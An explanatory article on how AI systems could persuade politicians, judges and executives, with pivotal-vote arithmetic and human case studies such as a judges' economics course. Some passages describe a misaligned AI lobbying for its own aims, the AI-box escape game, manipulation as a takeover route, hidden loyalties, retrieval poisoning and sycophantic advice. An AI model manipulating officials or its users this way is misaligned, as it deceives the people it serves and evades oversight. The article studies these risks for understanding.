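# AI persuasion of politicians, civil servants, judges and executives

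## What elite persuasion is and how AI can take part in it

Elite persuasion means changing the beliefs or decisions of politicians, civil servants, judges and executives whose decisions bind or strongly affect many other people. Mass persuasion aims at a large public, such as an electorate. Lobbyists, lawyers, advisers and letter-writers have long practised elite persuasion, and artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now do some of this work. They write arguments, answer an official's questions, summarise relevant documents and draft letters in other people's voices, either for a paying client or for the official's own staff.

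A vote in California shows how many parties can try to influence a single decision. The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution in and around Los Angeles. On June 6, 2025, its board voted 7 to 5 against two rules on gas furnaces and water heaters, according to the agency's record, *Proposed Amended Rules (PAR) 1111 and 1121*. The rules would have set rising sales targets for zero-emission models and charged manufacturers a fee for each gas unit. The agency's staff supported the rules and estimated that they would prevent about 2,500 premature deaths. The rules would have passed if two of the seven opponents had voted for them.

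CalMatters (2025) described a five-hour hearing on pollution rules proposed to Southern California's air board, which drew more than 200 speakers and more than 30,000 written comments. Gas companies, builders and environmental groups had all argued their case, and the day before the vote a federal prosecutor threatened to sue if the rules passed. The board rejected them. Eight months later, *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that more than 20,000 of the comments had come through CiviClick, a Washington company that markets an "AI-powered" platform for grassroots advocacy. The consultant who ran the campaign did not answer questions about who had paid for it. When the agency's security team wrote to a small sample of the supposed senders, five replied, of whom two confirmed their messages and three said they knew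 nothing about them.

Five replies are too few to estimate how many of 20,000 letters were false, and the agency drew no conclusion from them. CiviClick's chief executive suggested that the three had forgotten. He also said that AI did not write the letters in this campaign, though other clients were using the tool that writes letters with AI.

It is even harder to establish whether the letters changed any votes. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the flood of letters almost certainly influenced the board, which normally gets a handful of comments on an agenda item. Board members gave other reasons. LAist reported that some cited the threatened lawsuit. In the Orange County Board of Supervisors' *The People finally win with latest AQMD ruling* (2025), air board members from Orange County credited the 250 or more people who spoke against the rules. The mayor of Riverside, who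 opposed the rules, called the gas company "just another voice" in KVCR News' *AQMD rejects rules to phase out gas heaters, appliances* (2025), and members who voted no said they were responding to constituents. The letters were presented as coming from constituents, so this answer does not rule out that they influenced the vote.

Regulators in the San Francisco Bay Area kept a similar rule the following year, though they voted 16 to 1 to delay it and add exemptions, as Reyes-Velarde reported in *New deadline for phaseout of gas water heaters*. The region isn't a clean comparison either, because a Sierra Club official had told the Los Angeles Times of a letter campaign there too, on another platform that advertises its use of AI.

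### How it differs from persuading the public

The two kinds of persuasion differ in more than the size of the audience.

| | Elite persuasion | Mass persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | One person to a few hundred, whom the persuader can name | Thousands to millions, mostly strangers |
| Channel | Meetings, briefs, testimony, letters, memos, office software | Advertising, news, social media, public chatbots |
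| Expertise | Often high on procedure and on the decision maker's own field, patchy elsewhere | Usually low on any single issue |
| Opposing advice | Often built into the process, through opposing counsel, rival lobbyists or colleagues | Whatever each person happens to come across |
| Filters | Staff choose and condense what gets through | Platforms rank content, and few people have an assistant |
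| Success | A vote, a ruling, a contract, a changed clause | An average shift in attitudes or vote share |

The last row shows why elite persuasion is hard to study. A persuasive effect is the shift in attitude or behaviour relative to a comparison group, usually measured in percentage points. With thousands of members of the public, an experimenter can show a message to half and compare them with the rest. The air board had twelve voting members and voted once, and there was no comparison board that had not seen the letters. However, each member's pivotal probability, the chance that one person's vote decides the outcome, was far higher than an ordinary voter's.

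Persuasion *by* elites, in which citizens are the targets, is a separate subject with a confusingly similar name. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models a governing elite that needs majority support and can pay to change the share of the public that backs a policy. The cost is strictly convex in the size of the change, so doubling the change more than doubles the cost. In the model, a single elite that intervenes at all pushes opinion towards an even split, because it can then win a majority for either policy later at low cost.

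Kunievsky also remarks that convex costs make a small group much easier to persuade than a whole society. But this is an assumption of the model, and the small group in it is part of the public, with no staff, no opposing counsel and no voting record to defend. The remark is therefore not evidence that decision makers are easy targets.

### Where persuasion stops

*Artificial Influence* (2023) defines AI persuasion as a process by which AI systems alter the beliefs of their users. The definition deliberately leaves out intent, since a system may shift beliefs in ways its designers never planned. This is useful for studying the tools officials use, because a slant has the same effect on a decision whether or not anyone meant it. But it also makes persuasion harder to distinguish from plain error. For example, if a summary drops a zero from a cost estimate, the decision may change although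 nobody has argued for anything. In practice, a slant differs from random mistakes because it keeps pushing decisions in the same direction.

Manipulation changes a person's mind by hiding or falsifying something they would want to know, or by appealing to fear or vanity instead of giving reasons. Ordinary lobbying does some of this too. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) points out that much existing political advocacy is selective or misleading, so the fair test of an AI system is whether it does better or worse than that.

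Coercion and bribery change the consequences of a choice for the decision maker, and can succeed without changing any belief about its merits. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of cases in which AI systems misled people, similarly distinguishes soft power, which works through appeal, prestige and positive persuasion, from hard power, which works through coercion. Real cases mix the two: the prosecutor's letter to the air board was a threat, but it also made a legal argument that a member could find convincing. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) illustrates persuasion with an AI system that gets a dictator to further its goals in exchange for technological or political advantages. That looks more like a bribe, and a defence against clever arguments would do little to stop it.

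### Four routes to a decision maker

Most of these AI systems are large language models. Developers train such a model to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, then train it further to give replies that people rate highly. The text includes legal pleadings, briefing notes, sermons and angry letters to the council, which is why one model can argue a case, advise on it and imitate somebody who cares about it. Barnes (2021), in *Risks from AI persuasion*, thought the technology was unusually well suited to persuasion because developers can ask people right after a conversation whether it persuaded them. Barnes calculated that $100 million would buy 30 million ten-minute training conversations at $20 an hour. Developers could not get that many conversations with judges, so any skill a model gained from talking to paid participants would have to carry over to a very different audience.

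An AI advocate is an AI system that argues for a position to a decision maker, openly or under a false identity. A trade association might offer legislators a chatbot that defends its draft amendment at any hour, or have a model write to each of them and adapt to every reply. A client is the party most likely to direct such a system. In the experiments of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, AI beat both lay and expert persuaders, and the paper concludes that organisations could use it in place of the professionals they employ in text-based campaigns. That finding does not cover a lobbyist's access and long-standing relationships. A hostile state could run the same kind of advocate under a think tank's name. The AI's developer could also use it to promote the developer's own interests, and a misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend,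 might argue for its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests that such a system would press for more data centres and less regulation of AI. Some companies want the same things, so the argument alone would not reveal who was behind it.

Decision makers or their staff start the conversation with an AI adviser, asking it for summaries, drafts, analysis or recommendations. *Risks from AI persuasion* describes how trust in such an assistant could build up. The assistant is reliably right about everyday matters, which the user can check. The user then begins to rely on it for questions they can't check, and eventually lets it decide which news to pass on. The paper is about the general public, but a minister with forty decisions waiting has more reason than most people to rely on an assistant this way. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough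 checking, also encourages this reliance.

An AI adviser's developer has the most direct control over it, through training and standing instructions, and a government can put pressure on the developer. Barnes cites two chatbots in China, one from Microsoft, whose makers withdrew and altered them in 2017 to stop negative remarks about the ruling party. A client or foreign state without that kind of influence would have to tamper with the system or with what it reads. Advice can also be skewed without anyone intending it. If a developer trains a system on customer approval, it will drift towards telling people what they want to hear, and an official will get good arguments for a policy they already favour. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes that a misaligned adviser could nudge someone choosing between two options towards the one that suits it, which would not require arguing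 openly. Even honest advisers can pose a problem. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that when events move fast and AI systems give conflicting advice, people may be unable to judge between them, although much of the advice is accurate.

False senders deceive officials about who is speaking, or how many people are, though the argument in the message may be ordinary. Impersonation borrows the identity of a particular person, such as a colleague or a known expert. Astroturfing fakes grassroots support, for example with letters from constituents who did not write them. Officials have long been able to spot a letter campaign by its identical wording, but language models can vary the wording with little effort. CiviClick advertises AI help with custom letters as an alternative to repetitive form letters. The campaign that sent letters to the air board was conventional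 mobilisation with better software if the people named on them agreed to send them, and astroturfing if they did not. The text alone would look the same either way. The steerer is usually a client who prefers to stay hidden. A hostile state has a stronger motive to hide, because an official would discount the same message under its real name. A misaligned AI would share that motive, and so would a developer lobbying over its own regulation.

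The remaining route is to influence the people and AI tools that a decision maker relies on. The decision maker never meets the persuader, and so has no reason to be on guard. A board member who reads a four-page memo on a two-year rulemaking depends on whoever wrote it, and perhaps on whatever software condensed the comments. A client or a hostile state can court the analyst who writes the memo, or plant text in documents that the office's AI tool will retrieve. The tool's developer, or a rogue employee there, can build a secret loyalty into it, which is a hidden disposition to serve one person or group against the tool's users.

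An AI system acting for itself could also work through other people. The essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that the heads of AI companies would be its first and most obvious targets, since they already expect good things of their own creations and control software that reaches almost everyone. A reader's comment below the essay imagines a likeable system whose human admirers help it win over a politician who normally avoids computers. This is speculation, and the essay supports it mainly with cases of chatbots drawing users into delusion. Another commenter doubts that superhuman persuasion will come soon, because humans have been evolving to persuade one another for a very long time. Barnes argues that our ancestors also had strong reasons to become hard to manipulate, so short exchanges with untrusted strangers should rarely change what people do. This objection applies most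 to an AI advocate that approaches someone cold, and much less to an adviser that someone has used daily for a year or to a trusted aide.

### Early history of the idea

The worry about AI persuasion predates language models and began with a single decision maker. In 2002 Yudkowsky set out a thought experiment in which a superhuman AI that can communicate only by text tries to talk its human gatekeeper into releasing it. He played the AI in two chat games that year. According to the wiki article *AI-box experiment*, he won both, then lost two of three later games with money at stake. The players kept the conversations secret, and Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Under the protocol he wrote after the first two games, the gatekeeper alone decides whether to release the AI. He also suggested that others try a variant in which the AI must convince most or all of a committee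 of gatekeepers.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) considered a wider range of targets. According to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 8*, the book lists social manipulation among six "superpowers" that could help an AI take control of the world. Its uses range from escaping human control to winning support and encouraging particular courses of action. Barnes's *Risks from AI persuasion* then considered society at large and weaker systems, such as companions and assistants, that might shape opinion well before any superintelligence exists, though Barnes rated the danger well below that of standard alignment failures. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* has since returned to powerful people, arguing that a superhuman persuader would have most influence where power is heavily concentrated.

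## Why a few decision makers can matter more than many voters

Whether it pays to persuade one official or a hundred thousand voters comes down to a multiplication:

*expected effect = chance of reaching the person × shift in their choice × pivotal probability × size of the decision's consequences*

Suppose a company has a 50% chance of getting one member of a nine-member commission to read its argument. If she reads it, the probability that she votes yes rises by 10 percentage points. Her vote decides the outcome 27% of the time, and a yes is worth $1 billion to the company. The attempt is worth 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.27 × $1 billion, or about $14 million.

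Research on mass persuasion mostly concerns how many people receive a message and how likely they are to accept it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) treat these as the two steps of persuasion in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, add the chance that a vote is decisive. They reason that campaigns might spend effort in proportion to that chance multiplied by the number of votes each dollar changes. For decision makers, the chance of accepting the message and the chance of deciding the outcome can be large enough to make up for a tiny audience.

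### How often one vote decides

A minister who can sign an order alone always decides the outcome. When a group decides by majority, one member's vote changes the result only if the other votes are split closely enough. The classic calculation, which *Voting power and Qualified Majority Voting with a "no vote" option* (2008) attributes to Penrose, treats every other member's vote as an independent coin flip. On a nine-member court, the other eight justices can then vote in 2⁸ = 256 equally likely ways. In C(8,4) = 70 of these, they split four to four, so the ninth justice decides the case 70/256, or about 27%, of the time.

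| Who decides | How the others must split | Chance that one vote decides |
|---|---|---|
| One official | No others | 100% |
| Nine-member court | 4 to 4 | 27% |
| Twelve-member board that needs seven yes votes | 6 to 5 in favour | 23% |
| 101-member chamber | 50 to 50 | 8% |
| 10 million voters, coin flips | Evenly | 0.025% |
| 10 million voters, realistic close election | Evenly | 0.00013% |

The twelve-member board is the same size as the one in Los Angeles that rejected the gas-furnace rules. For large groups, *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power* (Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx, 2002) approximates a voter's chance of casting the deciding vote as √(2/πn), where n is the number of voters. The chance falls only with the square root of n, so a voter in an electorate a hundred times larger has a tenth of the chance.

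Treating votes as independent coin flips greatly overstates the chance that one vote decides an election. In ten million flips, the share of heads would almost always be within 0.05 percentage points of 50%. Real elections are rarely that close, partly because a recession or a scandal moves millions of people the same way. Gelman and colleagues counted about 20,000 contested races for the US House of Representatives across a hundred years and found no ties. If each race had consisted of 200,000 coin flips, we would expect well over a dozen ties.

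A better method treats the vote share as uncertain. The chance that one vote decides the election is roughly the probability density of the vote share at 50%, divided by the number of voters. If the share follows a normal distribution around 50% with a standard deviation of 3 points, the density there is 1/(0.03 × √(2π)), or about 13.3. Dividing by 10 million voters gives a chance of about 1.3 in a million, which is about 190 times lower than the coin-flip figure. Even that figure assumes a close race, and if the expected share were 56%, the chance would drop to about 0.2 in a million.

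Data from US and European elections support the second method. Gelman and colleagues found that the chance of a decisive vote is roughly proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of voters, so it falls much faster than the square-root rule implies. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024) that the chance can't fall much below 1/n unless the election is a foregone conclusion. His proof covers only elections with a single level, which excludes the US presidency. Gelman, Silver and Edlin used state polls in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (2009) to estimate that the average voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election, and that voters in the closest states had a chance of about 1 in 10 million.

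### What the same shift costs among voters

Suppose a persuader raises one justice's probability of voting yes by 10 pp. Under the coin-flip assumption for the court, the probability of a yes ruling rises by 0.10 × 27% = 2.7 pp. To move the close election by as much, the persuader would need to shift about 206,000 voters by the same 10 pp, because 206,000 × 0.10 × 1.33 in a million is also 2.7 pp. If voters were also modeled as coin flips, about 1,100 would be enough. The number of voters equivalent to one justice therefore depends heavily on how one models the election.

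A 10 pp shift in 206,000 people amounts to about 20,600 expected votes. Chen and colleagues provide a way to estimate what such votes cost. In their first experiment, the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet talked with participants about letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition. Support rose by about 13 pp immediately afterwards, compared with a group that watched an unrelated video, and about 5 pp of that remained five weeks later. The researchers then tried to recruit people for such conversations outside the experiment. Just under $200 of advertising on Meta's platforms produced 55 conversations, at $3.68 each including the cost of running the model. At 5 pp per conversation, that is $74 per persuaded voter. The cost fell to $53 when people were offered a dollar to chat, and to $48 when they were hired through a paid survey site.

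At $48 to $74 each, the 20,600 votes would cost between $1.0 million and $1.5 million. This estimate is uncertain because it assumes that support for a policy, which the experiment measured, converts into votes, and that the chatbot would work as well in the field as in a survey where people are paid for their attention. The researchers discounted conventional video advertising much more heavily. They asked twelve experts how much of its survey effect would survive in the real world and used the lowest answer, 1%, which gave a cost of $100 per persuaded voter. With the median answer of 14%, advertising would cost about $7 per voter. If the chatbot also kept only 14% of its effect, its price would rise to between $340 and $530 per voter. Depending on the method and the discount, the same 20,600 votes could cost $150,000 or $11 million.

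Getting voters to take part may limit the campaign more than money does. Of 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering a dollar, 73 had a conversation in which they made at least two statements. If all 10 million voters saw it and responded at that rate, the campaign would gain about 4,400 votes, roughly a fifth of what it needs.

If the two decisions matter equally, any legal or illegal method that achieves the 10 pp shift for less than $1 million beats the chatbot campaign, though this comparison doesn't estimate what persuading a justice would cost. The stakes are rarely equal, because an election settles thousands of later decisions, including who sits on the court. *Takeaways from a divisive Supreme Court term that expanded Trump’s power* (Fritze, 2026) notes that President Trump appointed three of the nine current justices. The fourth factor in the model can therefore favour the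 voters even when the third strongly favours the justice.

### When everyone knows how the others will vote

*The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power* (2022) lists the two assumptions behind the 27% figure, which are that votes are independent and that each is equally likely to be yes or no. Neither justices nor voters behave this way. The assumptions suit someone designing a constitution, who wants to ignore what particular members think, but a persuader wants to know those members' views.

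Suppose six of nine justices will each vote yes with 99% probability, and the other three with 1%. Each of the six then casts the deciding vote about 5% of the time, and each of the three about 0.1% of the time. If instead four justices are that reliable on each side, the ninth casts the deciding vote 92% of the time, nearly as often as a sole decider. Knowing a court's blocs therefore moves each justice's estimated chance of being decisive towards 0 or 1, and a persuader can use this to choose whom to approach. But the blocs have to be very reliable. If the six vote yes with only 90% probability and the three with 10%, each of the six still casts the deciding vote 26% of the time, almost as often as if every justice flipped a coin.

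In the term that ended in mid-2026, the US Supreme Court decided 58 cases on their merits. Fritze (2026), in *It's a 6-3 Supreme Court*, counted 13 in which the six conservatives outvoted the three liberals. No single justice could have changed the result in any of those 13. Fritze also reports that three conservatives and three liberals formed the majority that ruled against the president's global tariffs. A persuader who had relied on the usual blocs would have misjudged which justices mattered in that case.

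How often a judge is in the majority is also a poor guide to their influence. The legal news site SCOTUSblog found that Chief Justice Roberts was in the majority in 95% of decisions in the 2024–25 term. But 42% of that term's decisions were unanimous, and one justice switching sides in a unanimous case would add a dissent without changing the outcome.

Having more votes doesn't always give a decision maker more power. Gelman and colleagues describe four representatives who hold 12, 9, 6 and 2 votes. Any two of the first three form a majority, so those three have equal power, and the one with 2 votes can never affect the result. A lobbyist who spent twice as much on the representative with 12 votes as on the one with 6 would waste the extra money.

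### How the structure of a decision changes the odds

Many decisions never come to a vote. A persuader's chance of success then depends on whether any one of several officials can grant the request or all of them must agree. Suppose each attempt succeeds 10% of the time, independently of the others. If any of ten officials could grant the request, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If the request needs three signatures, the chance of getting all three is 0.1³, or 0.1%.

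The assumption of independence is weak here too. Officials who trained together and read the same briefings may all accept an argument or all dismiss it. In the extreme case, where whatever persuades one persuades all, both probabilities become 10%, and requiring three signatures gives no more protection than requiring one. This could happen if all three officials consulted the same AI adviser and accepted its slanted answer. A failed attempt can also make the others less likely to succeed, since an official who sees through a false approach may warn the other nine.

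Courts follow precedents, so one ruling can settle many later disputes among people who never appeared before the judge. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court allowed the president to fire the heads of independent agencies, discarding a precedent that had shaped the government since 1935. Changing how a judge reasons can have even wider effects, which is one reason economists have studied the effects of an economics course for federal judges.

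Control of the agenda gives one person power that a count of votes doesn't show. Suppose a three-member board chooses among three options by voting on two at a time. The first member prefers A to B to C, the second B to C to A, and the third C to A to B. If the chair puts A against B first, A wins, and C then beats A. If the chair puts B against C first, B wins, and A then beats B. If everyone votes for what they prefer, the chair can make any of the three options win by choosing the order. Someone who persuades the chair to change that order changes the outcome without changing anyone's view of the options.

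A mistaken decision matters more when nobody can reverse its effects. Fritze reports that an April 2026 ruling on the Voting Rights Act helped Republicans quickly redraw congressional districts in several Southern states before that year's midterm elections. A later court could overturn the ruling, but it could not easily rerun an election already held under the new maps.

Other institutions reduce the effect of persuading one official. A veto means that another person must also agree. Decisions can also be appealed, and if a higher court would reverse the altered ruling 60% of the time, only 40% of the expected effect remains. Rival lobbyists can give the official reasons to doubt what she has just heard, but they need to know that somebody has made the argument. That is easier to find out in a public hearing than when an official privately asks an AI adviser a question.

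These checks can depend on a single decision. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held that federal courts cannot review the Department of Homeland Security's decisions to end temporary protection from deportation for Haitians and Syrians. Fewer people can now undo such a decision, so whoever makes it is more likely to determine the outcome.

### Do individuals really change outcomes?

The model would be irrelevant if institutions produced the same decisions whoever was in charge. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) tested whether heads of government affect economic growth. Because a bad economy often brings a leader down, they studied leaders who died in office from illness or accident, whose deaths came at essentially random times. They excluded assassinations because unrest might cause them, which left 57 deaths between 1945 and 2000.

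For each death, they compared economic growth in the five years before with growth in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. If leaders made no difference, these changes in growth should have varied about as much as changes around any other date, but their variance was 31% higher. From this they infer that a leader one standard deviation better than another adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. When they repeated the test with dates five or six years before the deaths, the effect disappeared, as it should if the deaths caused it. Growth did not rise or fall on average, because some successors were better and others worse.

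The effect came from autocracies, where the estimate was 2.1 pp. In democracies the deaths made no detectable difference. Among autocrats, the effects were strong in countries without political parties and undetectable in countries with them. The subgroups are small, but the pattern fits the model's prediction that one person's choices count for more when fewer others can block them.

A leader's death is a much larger change than a successful piece of persuasion, because it replaces every decision the leader would have made, while a persuader may alter only one. Growth figures can also miss important decisions, since a prime minister could start a war or sign a harmful regulation without noticeably changing national income over five years. The absence of a growth effect in democracies is therefore weak evidence that their leaders' individual decisions don't matter.

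It is hard to identify which individual leaders matter. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) estimated the contributions of individual national leaders to economic growth and found that few were statistically distinguishable from zero. Leaders can still matter as a group, even when neither economists nor lobbyists can tell which ones do.

*Managing with Style* (Bertrand and Schoar, 2003) tracked just over 500 top executives who had each worked for at least three years in at least two large US companies. If executives carry their habits from one job to the next, two unrelated firms should behave more alike when the same person runs them. The study first accounted for each firm's permanent traits, the year and the firm's finances. Adding the executives' identities then explained, on average, over 4 percentage points more of the variation in firms' decisions, after a correction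 for the number of variables. The explained share rose from 25% to 36% for the number of acquisitions, but only from 39% to 41% for the ratio of debt to assets.

The results also suggest that the best person to persuade is not always the most senior. Most of the gain for acquisitions came from executives below the chief executive, especially division heads and chief operating officers. Finance chiefs had the strongest effect on a firm's ability to cover its interest payments.

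Bertrand and Schoar say that they did not estimate a causal effect. Boards choose managers, and a board that wants to buy competitors may hire someone known for doing so. In that case, changing the manager's mind might only lead the board to find another manager. Jones and Olken avoid this problem by studying deaths whose timing nobody chose. *CEO Behavior and Firm Performance* finds that a new chief executive takes three years to make a difference to a firm's performance, but a persuader who wants one acquisition approved does not need to wait that long.

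### Why exposure counts and averages mislead

Reports on influence campaigns often count how many people saw a message, which treats everyone as equally likely to be pivotal and their decisions as equally consequential. In the close election above, a campaign that reaches a million voters and shifts their choice by 0.1 pp on average gains 1,000 expected votes and changes the probability of the outcome by about 0.13 pp. The 10 pp shift in one justice's vote changes the probability of a ruling by 2.7 pp, about twenty times as much, with a millionth of the audience.

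A persuader targeting a twelve-member board has only a dozen people to reach, and reading submissions is part of their job. Chen and colleagues concluded in 2025 that chatbots probably posed no substantial threat to democratic societies through mass persuasion, mainly because so few people would choose to talk politics with one, though they expected the risk to grow as more people used chatbots. That was a sensible reason for calm about elections, but it is little evidence about the risk to a small board.

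Average effects can also hide this risk. If an AI system with 10 million users shifted ten officials by 10 pp each and left everyone else unmoved, its average effect would be 0.00001 pp. An experiment with 5,000 participants, half of them in a comparison group, has a standard error of about 1.4 pp on a yes-or-no question, so it could not detect an effect that small. A random sample of that size would also almost certainly include none of the ten officials.

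Averaging over questions can hide harm even when a study includes the right people. An adviser that gives a minister 999 fair answers and one answer that shifts her choice by 10 percentage points has an average effect of 0.01 percentage points. If the slanted answer concerned an irreversible decision that only she could make, the average would be almost useless as a measure of the harm.

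## What happened when people tried to persuade judges and politicians

Judges and politicians hear arguments for a living, so they could be harder to persuade than the public. A few researchers have measured how much persuasion sways real officials, always using human persuaders. The longest record comes from an economics course for US federal judges.

### Two weeks of economics for judges

In 1976 the legal scholar Henry Manne founded the Economics Institute for Federal Judges. It taught law and economics, a school of thought that assesses legal rules by their costs, benefits and effects on incentives. The course lasted at least two weeks, and classes could run from 9 a.m. to 10 p.m. The lecturers included Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson. Corporations and pro-business foundations paid for much of it, and judges stayed free at a beachside hotel, where their families could join them. By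 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended.

In *Ideas Have Consequences*, Ash, Chen and Naidu (2026) used the course to test whether ideas change rulings. Comparing judges who attended with those who never did would be misleading, because Republican appointees were slightly more likely to attend and future attendees already used more economic language than their colleagues.

The researchers therefore compared judges who attended the course with one another. Suppose two judges sit on the same court, and one takes the course in 1980 and the other in 1984. If the first judge's votes change after 1980 while the second's stay the same until 1984, the course is a likely cause. Comparing each judge's later votes with her own earlier ones removes the effect of her permanent leanings. Comparing the two judges in the same year removes the effect of anything that influenced the whole court that year.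 These courts mostly assign cases at random, so trained judges did not simply get different kinds of cases.

The method fails if judges signed up just as their views were changing. The admission rule makes this less likely. From 1977 until the late 1980s, more judges applied than the course could hold, and the organisers admitted them first come, first served, moving late applicants to later sessions. The year a judge attended therefore depended partly on how many others had applied first. The party of the president who appointed a judge helped predict whether the judge attended, but not when. Older judges tended to attend earlier, and the researchers adjusted for that. A judge whose views were shifting might still have applied sooner.

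The data cover about 200,000 circuit court decisions from 1970 to 2005 and about a million criminal sentences that district judges imposed from 1992 to 2003. Circuit courts are the appeals courts just below the Supreme Court, and district judges run trials. The estimates below come from Ash and colleagues' October 2024 manuscript and cover the first few years after the course. The ranges are calculated from the standard errors.

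| Outcome | Change after the course | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Economic language in circuit opinions | +0.36 standard deviations | 0.10 to 0.61 |
| Circuit votes against labour and environmental agencies | +16 pp | 3 to 29 pp |
| Conservative circuit votes in labour and regulation cases (small hand-coded sample) | +30 pp | 5 to 56 pp |
| Conservative circuit votes in other cases (same source) | +6 pp | −9 to 20 pp |
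| District judge imposes a prison sentence after conviction | +6 pp | 1 to 12 pp |

The researchers measured how close the wording of each opinion was to a short list of terms typical of the field, such as "externality" and "transaction costs". Judges seem to have picked up the concepts of economics but not its quantitative methods, since they did not start using more statistical vocabulary. Their opinions also did not come to resemble law journals in general.

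The sentencing result is the most surprising, because the course did not emphasise criminal law. Economists of the time often argued that harsh penalties could make up for a low chance of catching offenders, and judges may have drawn that conclusion from a general lesson about incentives. Measuring the course's influence only on the topics in its timetable would have missed this effect.

### How solid the estimates are

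The direction of these effects is more credible than their size. According to the manuscript's summary of the data, judges voted against the labour and environmental agencies 87% of the time on average, which leaves little room for a rise of 16 points. Judges' votes on these agencies had also begun to drift in the three years before they attended. The drift disappears under several reasonable adjustments, but the researchers accept that some judges may already have been turning conservative. The effects on language and on agency votes hold when each judge is given equal weight in each year, but not when each case is given equal weight.

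The sentencing estimate rests on only about 71,000 of the million sentences, because the informative ones are those that attending judges imposed in the years around the course. The researchers also could not rule out that sentencing was already changing before judges attended.

Ash and colleagues compare the course with other kinds of persuasion by calculating a persuasion rate, the share of people who change their behaviour among those who would not have behaved that way anyway. They use their most cautious estimate, a 5-point rise in conservative votes in economics cases over the long run. Judges who attended had voted conservatively 46% of the time before the course, so the rate is 0.05/(1 − 0.46), or 9%. Other economists had found a rate of 11.6% for the effect of Fox News on Republican voting. By the same 5-point estimate, the course could explain a tenth of the rise in judicial conservatism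 from the mid-1970s to the early 2000s. But the estimate has a standard error of 7 points, so the true effect could easily be zero, and both comparisons are only illustrations.

It is also unclear how many outcomes the course changed. By 2005, circuit judges who had taken it had voted in 84,286 decisions. They sat in panels of three, so changing one judge's vote would alter the result only if the other two disagreed. In 1993 Judge Grady Jolly, a graduate of the course, rejected an Environmental Protection Agency order as "arbitrary and capricious", in an opinion that courts have since cited more than 200 times. Nobody can know how he would have ruled without the course, though he later said it gave him a principled basis for deciding close cases.

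Persuading one judge would have more effect if her colleagues then picked up the ideas from her. In a draft dated March 2019, Ash and colleagues reported "extensive spillovers". Judges who had sat with a trained colleague used more economic language in their next opinions. The 2024 manuscript reports little evidence of this, finding no clear change in judges' language or votes as more of their colleagues attended the training. But the test is too imprecise to show whether the ideas spread a good deal or not at all. If a judge's colleagues went from entirely untrained to entirely trained, the estimated change in her votes against the agencies is −3 pp, with a range from −24 to +19 pp.

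Claims about antitrust law, which limits monopolies and price-fixing, also weakened between versions. The abstract of a 2022 working paper by Ash and colleagues said that judges who attended the course favoured laxer antitrust enforcement, but the published abstract omits this. The manuscript's main antitrust test has only about 100 cases and mostly finds no clear effect. Manne had stressed antitrust when raising money for the course. By his own account, he asked eleven large corporations for $10,000 each in letters that related the course "heavily to antitrust", and all eleven paid.

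### Was it the ideas or the beach hotel?

The course combined lectures with two weeks of free accommodation, respected company and new contacts. Every judge who heard the lectures also got these other benefits, so the data can't directly show how much the lectures alone influenced them.

Some results suggest that the content mattered. Judges began to write more like economists, which a stay in a pleasant hotel would not explain. Their votes moved more in labour and regulation cases than in others, although the ranges in the table overlap. Prison sentences rose by less than 5 points for drug crimes and by 8 points for other crimes. This fits with the fact that Friedman usually opened his lectures with the case for legalising drugs, but chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

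Other results suggest that the relationships that followed the course mattered. The centre that ran it mailed judges further material and invited them to more events, and some took advanced courses. Republican appointees who attended were more likely to join the Federalist Society, a network of conservative lawyers. Judges who attended also hired more clerks from George Mason University's law school, the centre's later home, than judges who never did. Clerks often help draft opinions, and Ash and colleagues cite research showing that a change in clerks' ideology sometimes shifts a Supreme Court justice's votes. Part of the effect may therefore have come from the judges' staff.

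The reputation of economics may have helped too. Ash and colleagues suggest that judges would have seen through crude advocacy, but that academic norms oblige economists to report their findings, even unwelcome ones. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's model of persuasion, a speaker bound in this way can persuade even a listener who knows the speaker is biased.

Suppose a judge believes that 30 out of 100 rules do more harm than good, and strikes a rule down only if it has at least a 50% chance of being harmful. Without further information, she upholds all 100. An economist who dislikes regulation then offers a test that flags every harmful rule, along with 30 of the 70 sound ones. A flagged rule has a 50% chance of being harmful, so the judge strikes down all 60. She knows how the test works and what the economist wants, and by her own standard she is still right to rely on it. She makes 30 mistakes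 with or without the test, but using it means she strikes down sound rules instead of upholding harmful ones, so her mistakes now favour the regulated companies rather than the regulators.

The researchers did not test this interpretation, but it would help explain why the course appealed to people who disliked its politics. District Judge Robert Carter called himself a social progressive and thought the economists had "Neanderthal views on race and social policy", but he credited the course with leading him to measure the cost of a social good against the gain.

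Someone can change a judge's mind without misleading her. Ash and colleagues cite Baye and Wright, who found that judges with this kind of training were less likely to have their antitrust decisions appealed, which may mean they made better decisions. They also cite Azgad-Tromer and Talley, who found that utility regulators set prices more in line with standard financial theory after a course in finance. In both cases, officials learned something useful from teachers who had a view about how they should use it.

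### Getting a meeting

A judge who signs up for a two-week course has already agreed to listen. Most persuaders first have to get someone's attention, and experiments can measure whether they succeed separately from whether they change anyone's mind.

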